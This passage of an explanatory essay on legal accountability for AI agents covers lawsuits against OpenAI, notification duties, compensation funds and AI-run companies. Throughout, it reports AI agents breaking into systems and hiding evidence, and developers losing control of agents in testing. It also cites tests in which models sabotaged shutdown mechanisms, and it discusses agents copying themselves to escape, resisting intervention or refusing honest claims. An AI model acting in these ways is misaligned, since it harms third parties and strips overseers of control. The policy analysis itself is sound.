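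LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. In the complaint, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law by accessing Hugging Face's systems "[k]nowingly and without permission". LASST also relies on the state's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy, and argues that OpenAI is responsible as both developer and deployer.

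LASST knows of no AI agent that has ever hacked it, but says the attack harmed it indirectly by forcing it to divert staff and money to explaining the incident to regulators and the public. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". The claim of harm looks like the weakest point in LASST's case, since any group that chose to comment on an accident could say the same. The ban on the autonomy defence, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, applies to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is LASST rather than Hugging Face.

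LASST wants the court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other companies' systems without permission and to make OpenAI change how it develops AI. It asks for no money except legal costs, according to Punto Informatico. If LASST won, other companies would be better protected, but Hugging Face would still have paid for its own repairs.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the attack. The suit was mainly over ChatGPT's effects on children and what OpenAI had told the public about its safety. A federal judge later returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

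On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction, citing the Hugging Face attack and intrusions into government websites. He wants OpenAI not to develop new models without independent safeguards and approval, and to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes the motion's claim that OpenAI and Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, some of the intrusions happened without OpenAI's knowledge. If so, OpenAI could not have warned the victims at the time.

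Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The nonprofit groups sued on 12 November to stop the five companies from developing more advanced models. Both the motion and the suit cite past intrusions mainly as evidence of future danger.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own case on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, a danger or disturbance that affects many people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the complaint also covers access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June. Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take away any profits it made through misconduct and impose penalties of up to $2,500 on each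 defendant for each violation.

Bonta's "80 known incidents" come from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. They aren't 80 confirmed attacks. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted each agent or each misleading statement separately. Either way, the penalties would go to public funds.

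Bonta also asks OpenAI to return money or property it gained through unfair competition. That might not cover Hugging Face's repairs, because Hugging Face paid that money to the people who did the work, not to OpenAI. As of December, none of these cases appears to have produced a ruling on the intrusions. Even if all the plaintiffs win, the direct victims may receive little or nothing.

The lawsuits could still help outsiders by making records public. A court can order a company to hand over documents that an ordinary outsider could hardly obtain by asking. Bonta's office says it doesn't know the full scale of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Pusateri says OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports and will keep working with the office.

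### What public documents offer an outsider

The difficulty of finding out what an agent did, and of challenging it, extends well beyond OpenAI. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, all released since 2020, to see how well a reader could trace an action from the permission behind it to the repair of any damage. They reviewed 46 research papers and 17 other items, such as technical guides and governance frameworks, and deliberately chose documents that described in detail how the agents worked.

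One person rated each document on a list of functions, including logs, approval steps, ways to undo an action and routes for challenging it. The rater marked each function "present", "partial", "unclear", "absent" or not applicable, using "present" only if the document described the function explicitly. A feedback form didn't count as a route for challenging an action unless the document also explained how someone would review the complaint.

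| What the documents describe | Clearly | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 |
| Logs or other monitoring | 37 | 23 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 |
| Ways to undo or repair an action | 2 | 38 |
| A route to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

Thirty documents made it clear that an agent could affect outsiders, but at least 29 of them didn't clearly explain how an outsider could object. The only clear explanation came from general work on making AI decisions open to challenge, not from a description of a working agent. Shi and DiFranzo say documents that recognised effects on third parties also rarely provided for notifying those parties, but they didn't rate notice as a separate function, so they have no count to support this.

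They acknowledge that they didn't choose the documents to be representative, that no second person checked the ratings, and that companies may have unpublished safeguards. Some gaps are also unsurprising because several of the research papers describe tests in which an agent serves an imaginary airline or shop, with no real customers to notify. The study is better evidence that people who write about agents neglect outsiders than that companies with real customers do.

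Even so, Shi and DiFranzo identify a problem with relying on logs. When an agent changes a booking for several travellers, it may leave a complete record, and the customer who asked for the change can refer to the conversation. Another traveller may know only that her seat is gone. She can't ask for the record if she doesn't know that an agent acted or which company ran it.

They propose giving each important action a reference number. An outsider could use it to find out what the agent did that involved her, on what basis, which company is responsible and how to have the action corrected. She wouldn't see the rest of the log, which might contain other people's private information. The company would need to keep the records long enough for her to discover the problem, but not indefinitely.

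This would work well for the traveller, because the airline could print the number on the cancellation notice. It would help the woman less, because she receives no notice when the agent gives her address to someone else. The retailer would first have to notice the disclosure and contact her.

### Requiring companies to tell the people affected

Legislators could require companies to tell outsiders when an agent breaks into their systems or exposes their data. European data protection law already does this in part. A company normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to inform the regulator, and it must tell the people affected without undue delay if the breach puts them at high risk.

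A serious objection to that starting point is that a company never starts the clock if it doesn't look for intrusions. What a company reports can also be used against it. OpenAI told California's attorney general how many agents it had lost, and the number is now in his complaint against the company, so another developer might conclude that it is safer not to count.

A law could address this by requiring developers, for example, to review the logs of risky tests within 30 days and notify any victims within another three days. Under that rule, Australia would have heard about the Medicare files by 21 July, 51 days earlier than it did. Courts could also reduce penalties for companies that report promptly and increase them for those that should have found an intrusion but didn't look.

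The duty to notify should apply only to serious incidents. At one error in 500, the retailer's agent makes about four mistakes a day. If the retailer wrote to someone about each one, people would soon stop reading the letters. A disclosed home address should always count as serious, because only the person who lives there knows how dangerous the disclosure is.

### Making agents traceable

One way to make agents traceable, as Shambaugh wants, is to give each one an identifier that links it to its operator, as a number plate links a car to its keeper. With such identifiers, Hugging Face could have looked up whose agents had attacked it instead of waiting several days for OpenAI to make the connection.

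The agents outsiders most need to trace are the least likely to identify themselves. An operator who wants to stay hidden can remove the identifier, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide the evidence of what they had done. Number plates have the same weakness, since criminals can steal them, but they still help after most accidents because most drivers haven't tried to hide.

Identifiers would therefore be most useful for honest mistakes, such as an agent placing an order in the wrong person's name. When developers test agents' hacking skills, they could record every outside system the agents contact and let an independent body search the records when a victim reports an attack. The records would have gaps if an agent disabled the monitoring. They would also reveal a good deal about a developer's research, so the body would have to keep them confidential.

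### Paying from a common fund

A compensation fund could pay outsiders when nobody can find the responsible company or when that company can't afford the damages. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, similarly compensates victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers.

In the earlier example, the retailer's agent deleted the order database and left claimants $440,000 short. If 10,000 such retailers each had a 0.5% chance of this happening in a year, it would happen to about 50 of them, and claimants would be short $22 million in total. A fund could cover that shortfall by charging each retailer $2,200 a year, or about 0.3 cents per agent action. The levy seems affordable, since the agent itself costs about eight cents an action.

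But a flat levy, like a flat price rise by the developer, gives retailers no reason to be careful. The fund could give them some reason by charging more for agents with access to sensitive records and by recovering what it pays out from the responsible company when it can, although it couldn't recover much from a company that has already gone bankrupt.

A fund could also run out of money. In the earlier case of a faulty update that hits 1,000 retailers at once, the shortfall would be $440 million, equal to 20 years of levies. The fund would need its own insurance, a limit on each payment or a government guarantee. With a guarantee, taxpayers would bear part of the risk.

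Outsiders would also need a realistic way to prove their claims. The woman might be able to show that her former partner found her days after her friend ordered the present, but not which company's software gave him the address. The fund would turn away many of the people it was meant to help if it demanded proof of that, but it would need some evidence to deter false claims. It could pay a modest sum quickly when an AI disclosure looks likely, use its own powers to request the companies' logs, and pay the rest once it has checked them. None of this would help her if she never suspected an AI agent, so governments should introduce a duty to notify before they set up a fund.

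## Deciding whether the system itself can be made to bear a cost

A compensation fund takes its money from companies and sometimes from taxpayers. Some writers would rather have the AI agent pay, from a deposit in its name or through a company it runs. The European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic persons" that could be held liable in 2017, and Argentina's government proposed companies that AI agents could run in 2026. To judge any such arrangement, a regulator needs to know what a sanction would take away, who would actually lose it, and whether the agent would behave differently afterwards.

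### A deposit in the agent's name

Roman law let a master give a slave a fund to manage, called the peculium. People who traded with the slave could usually claim from the master only up to the fund's value. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes a "digital peculium" for AI agents, similar to an escrow account, with registered capital or insurance to cover the damage an agent might do. Victims might then collect without waiting for the companies involved to settle how much each owes.

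When the account pays out, the loss falls on whoever funded it, usually the deployer, and the agent loses nothing. Much the same is true of a wallet that the agent fills from its own earnings, since those earnings would otherwise have gone to its owner. The agent's behaviour changes only if the owner corrects it or the agent has some reason to protect the balance.

How much victims gain depends on where the money comes from and whom else they can sue. Suppose the retailer's agent has a $100,000 deposit when it deletes the order database and causes $2 million in valid claims. As before, the retailer has $1.5 million, the supplier pays $60,000 under its cap and no insurer pays.

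| Arrangement | Claimants receive | Claimants go without |
|---|---|---|
| No deposit | $1,560,000 | $440,000 |
| Deposit taken from the retailer's own $1.5 million | $1,560,000 | $440,000 |
| Deposit paid by an outside investor | $1,660,000 | $340,000 |
| Agent is a separate legal person, and only its deposit is available | $100,000 | $1,900,000 |

A deposit from the retailer's own money adds nothing to the total, although it could stop the owners from spending that $100,000 or a bank from claiming it first. In the last row, the retailer's expected loss falls from $7,500 a year to $500. The retailer would also have no financial reason to keep a separate backup, because even if the backup recovered 90% of the loss, the remaining claims would be $200,000, twice the deposit. A deposit should therefore set a minimum that victims can claim without capping the amount.

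Because AI agents can be copied, the law would also have to define what counts as a single agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* warns that a sanctioned agent could clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a "phoenix company" let an indebted business fail and start again under a new name. If every copy needed its own $100,000 deposit, someone who ran 17 copies for twenty minutes would have to tie up $1.7 million. If all the copies shared one deposit, that $100,000 would have to cover any damage done by all 17.

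### Would the agent care?

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that penalties would deter an agent. People fear fines and prison because they value their money and freedom, but AI agents value neither by default. Damage to an agent's reputation may not matter to it either.

Developers might try to build agents that do care about penalties, but Kolt argues that this could backfire. An agent that valued its own money could have interests opposed to those of the person it works for. Suppose the retailer took $40 from its agent's wallet for every wrong refund and nothing for refusing a valid one. To protect its balance, the agent would refuse every doubtful claim, including those from honest customers. The retailer could penalise wrongful refusals too, but only those that somebody noticed. An agent that valued its freedom would be worse, because it would have a reason to resist being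 switched off.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a different kind of penalty, imposed by other agents. Once someone has verified that an agent broke a rule, the agents that deal with it restrict what it may do, then restore its standing after it has made amends. The paper models this on a band of hunters in which even low-status members could sanction Cephu, an accomplished hunter. It acknowledges that nobody knows whether disapproval from other agents would change an AI agent's later conduct. The restrictions would still protect people from an agent indifferent to disapproval, provided it couldn't return under another name.

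### Counting the agents

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib treat the identity of agents as the first problem to solve. *How to Count AIs* opens with an invented case set in 2030. Someone lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using nearby access points, including a defence contractor's. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent named in the log. It is unclear whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen.

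The paper distinguishes two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity links an agent's action to a human who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identity separates the agents from one another, so that a penalty reaches the one that misbehaved. The paper argues that the law needs both, because a careful person may have no practical way of knowing or controlling what an agent will do. It compares this to a murder by a Walmart employee, where the law can punish the employee as well as Walmart. But the employee has a life and liberty to lose, and the comparison assumes that an AI agent also has something to lose, which is part of what the paper needs to prove.

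A thought experiment about identical twins, Anna and Betty, helps explain where one agent ends and another begins. Whenever either does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins share their goals and don't mind which of them succeeds, Anna may confess to everything while Betty carries on, or give Betty her money before a court can seize it. The law should then punish both. Similarly, to deter an AI agent, a court has to treat everything that shares its goals as one agent, which may not correspond to a single model or conversation.

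### How an Algorithmic Corporation would work

Their solution is the "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name. The structure works as follows:

1. Identifiable humans own the A-corp, so anyone can trace its official actions to them. They may be liable if they could reasonably have prevented a harm.
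2. The A-corp has a secure digital certificate. Without it, a contract or payment made in the company's name has no legal effect.
3. The owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can grant narrower permissions to other agents. It might let one agent buy packaging for up to $500 but not borrow money.
4. The A-corp owns the money and computing power that its agents use. Damages come out of these resources.

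The fourth step is meant to produce thick identity. Almost any goal takes resources, and an AI system can't run without computing power. A manager with long-term goals therefore has a reason to protect the A-corp's assets. It should test new agents, monitor what agents do, and give wide permissions only to those that share its goals, because a hostile agent could spend the money or commit a crime for which the A-corp would pay. A-corps whose managers do this badly should run out of money and close. The authors expect the survivors to behave like single agents with consistent goals and to take care to avoid damages.

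This offers an answer to Kolt, because the manager doesn't need to value money for its own sake if it needs money for something else. Even bacteria swim towards nutrients and away from toxins. But the answer applies only to an agent with plans that a fine would disrupt. Cutting next year's budget would matter little to an agent that exists for twenty minutes to fix an internet connection.

When a court fines an A-corp, the human owners lose part of their investment and the AI manager loses some of the means to pursue its goals. Victims can trace the company's contracts and payments through the certificate, but an agent doesn't have to present a certificate to break into a server or repeat someone's address. To link such an act to an A-corp, the victim would need other evidence, such as a record of whose computing power the agent used. The authors think voluntary adoption wouldn't be enough,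 so they also discuss legal mandates.

### Hu and Rong's three objections

Hu and Rong call A-corps the most rigorous proposal so far for giving agents an identity that is hard to copy or abandon. But they doubt that a penalty would reach whatever makes the decisions. To receive a consequence, that decision-maker would have to meet their four conditions.

The first objection is that making a company identifiable doesn't make its agents responsive to penalties. A fine leaves the company with less money but doesn't change the models inside it. But *How to Count AIs* requires only that the penalty affect the agent's goals and that the agent know about it while it works. An AI manager that reads about a $2 million penalty might buy a backup even though its weights haven't changed. This seems right about deterrence, which works before the harm occurs.

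There is little evidence that agents would respond in this way. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib have built an online simulation in which visitors can watch language models respond to changing legal penalties. But a model that changes its answer when a fine is described to it may not protect real money over a period of years.

Hu and Rong also object that competition removes badly run A-corps without teaching the agents inside them anything. That might not matter to outsiders if competition reliably removed the dangerous companies, but it does this poorly when disasters are rare. Suppose two A-corps run shops like the retailer's, each with a 0.5% yearly chance of losing its database, and only one spends $8,000 a year on a separate backup. The other has about a 95% chance of avoiding a loss for ten years, by which time it has saved $80,000. It could drive its careful competitor out of business long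 before it loses its own database.

The third objection is that an agent may value the A-corp only while the company is useful to it, if the agent wants to achieve something itself rather than merely see it done. Such an agent could copy its weights elsewhere and leave the company to pay. Hu and Rong cite tests by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which several of 13 leading models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish an assigned task. The most resistant model did so in up to 97% of trials, even when told to allow the shutdown.

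Those tests show that some models will defy a control to finish their work, but not that the models cared about being the ones to finish it, which the objection assumes. An escaped copy would also need computing power, and the A-corp owns the supply it had been using. But a manager with full control of the certificate could move the A-corp's money out before escaping, so the owners would need a spending limit that the manager couldn't change.

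Hu and Rong hope that future systems might receive penalties more directly. They cite Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that affected how often the model cheated or attempted blackmail. Developers might one day connect penalties to such representations and make the effect last. Nobody has built such a system, and Hu and Rong acknowledge that it might be able to suffer.

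### When an agent has outlived its owner

Suppose a man sets up an agent to sell digital pictures, pays for its server a year in advance, and dies without heirs. The agent keeps trading and copies an artist's work. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* argues that the law has to deal with agents that have no identifiable owner or guardian. If the agent counted as a legal person for this purpose, the artist could sue it, and a court could take damages from its account. The paper adds that a predictable cost would signal to other agents what the law prohibits, although that depends on whether they care about the cost.

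The artist gains from this only if the account has money in it. She may be able to collect from it without a court deciding whether software is a legal person. Maritime law has long allowed claims against a ship itself, which a court can sell to pay them, and a similar rule would let her claim against an agent's account.

Critics fear that giving an AI agent legal personhood would protect the people behind it. The agent could take the blame, as a human employee does in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", but the company would suffer even less because no employee would be harmed. User psychology could have the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues found that as systems behave more like people, users may attribute agency to them and hold the software accountable instead of its makers.

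The pragmatic case for giving an AI agent legal personhood is persuasive when its owner is really gone, because personhood then doesn't deprive the victim of anyone to sue. But if only agents without owners could become legal persons, some owners would try to disappear. Granting an agent personhood should therefore leave everyone who built, financed or released it as liable as before, in case one of them is found.

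### Agents built to have no owner

The retailer's database login lost its owner through neglect, and a contractor could still have disabled it. Some agents are designed to be harder to stop. A builder can give an agent sole control of the keys to its own cryptocurrency and run it in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip that protects a program even from the computer's owner. The agent can also rent machines from a network that no single company controls. Hu and Rong use the term "agentic sovereignty" for the ability this gives an agent to keep running and control resources despite outside intervention, and they regard it as the worst case for accountability. Sanctions might not stop such an agent or teach it anything.

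Suppose anonymous investors put $50,000 into an agent like this and it defrauds its customers. Legal personhood would let the customers sue the agent, but if only the agent could move the money, nobody could enforce a court order to pay them.

Rules therefore have to take effect before anyone releases the agent or when it needs an ordinary company's services. Hu and Rong's requirement that a person can always stop a high-stakes agent would rule out this agent. Server companies and cryptocurrency exchanges could also refuse agents that have neither a named owner nor a deposit.

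The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that companies run by algorithms should be banned because they would be useful mainly for crime and could move to the most permissive country. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that governments could impose conditions on access to American markets and computing power. Those conditions wouldn't stop an agent that stole its computing power, but they would make it much harder to run a business this way.

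### Argentina's proposal

Argentina's government sent its Senate a bill for a new general companies law in May 2026 (file PE-193/26, according to the Senado de la Provincia de Corrientes' *Resolución Nº 14*). The bill would create two relevant kinds of company, but neither would make an AI system a legal person. The company would hold the rights, debts and property, as iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados operadas por inteligencia artificial* explains.

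Article 14 covers the "automated company", which could do its ordinary business with AI agents instead of employees. According to researchers at the University of Buenos Aires, the original text also allowed AI agents to replace people on the board. Articles 258 to 265 cover decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which follow programmed rules and keep their records on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers.

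The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that the DAO could exist without shareholders but would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. If that liability ended once the DAO was running, it would do little for a customer whom an agent harmed five years later.

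President Javier Milei argues that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because regulators would have a named entity to deal with. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replies that removing a clearly accountable human creates the kind of liability gap that company law exists to prevent. Milei is right that a named entity helps, as Shambaugh's search for the operator of the agent that attacked him showed, but victims of a registered company with no money are almost as badly off as victims who can't identify who is responsible.

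In September, more than thirty civil society groups asked Senator Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's bloc, to remove both kinds of company. Infobae's *Organizaciones civiles le pidieron a Patricia Bullrich eliminar las sociedades automatizadas* (2026) reports their complaint that the representative could exist in name only, with no documented human supervision. They also want Article 102 to require a human to approve in advance any significant company decision that uses AI. C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas* quotes their warning about "shields of impunity".

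A judge and a prosecutor told senators that charges require an identifiable person, according to Minuto Uno's *No hay imputación sin personas*, and the country's main industry association also asked for both forms to be removed. Minuto Uno's *Del código al daño real* reports criticism that the bill requires neither insurance against software failures nor a traceable record of each decision, a gap that may matter more to victims.

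Committee debate resumed in August, as Ybarra reported in *Senado* (2026). That month Bullrich promised to require automated companies to have responsible humans, but the groups said in September that no such amendment had appeared. iProfesional later described the bill as still under discussion in the Senate. According to El Litoral's *Del Senado a Diputados*, the ordinary session was due to close on 30 November, after which unfinished bills would need an extension or a special session called by the government. The lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, has a separate bill, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, which also covers automated companies and DAOs, but its title refers to human responsibility.

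### American laws against AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022 through section 5-346 of its code. Utah's House Bill 249, which became law in 2024, forbids government bodies to grant or recognise it. Both laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further and bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or managers.

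These measures prevent a company from offering its software as the defendant, but they provide no money for victims and don't settle whether the deployer or the developer should pay. The Idaho and Utah laws may not block an A-corp, because the company, rather than the AI system, would be the legal person. Ohio's bill would block one, because an A-corp's managers are AI systems.

### A test for regulators

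The devices differ mainly in who bears the loss.

| Device | What a sanction takes | Who really loses it | Would the agent act differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit or wallet | Money in the account | Whoever supplied it or would have received it | Only if its owner corrects it or it plans around the balance |
| Personhood without assets | At most, a name on a register | The victim, who goes unpaid | Probably not |
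| Algorithmic Corporation | Money and computing power | The human owners | Perhaps, if the AI manager plans years ahead |

A regulator can test a proposal to make the system itself bear a cost by listing everyone a victim could sue, and how much each could pay, with and without the proposal in place. The regulator should also work out how much the person or company best able to prevent the harm expects to lose in each case. If the proposal takes someone off the list without increasing either the money available to victims or the incentive to prevent harm, it has only removed a defendant.

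The investor's $100,000 passes this test if it is added to the existing claims, because victims receive $100,000 more and nobody escapes liability. An A-corp could also pass if its agent would otherwise have no traceable owner. But if the retailer moved its own agent into an A-corp with $100,000 and stopped being liable, victims of the lost database would receive $1.46 million less and the retailer would have less reason to buy a backup. The regulator should refuse that arrangement unless the retailer remains liable for the rest.
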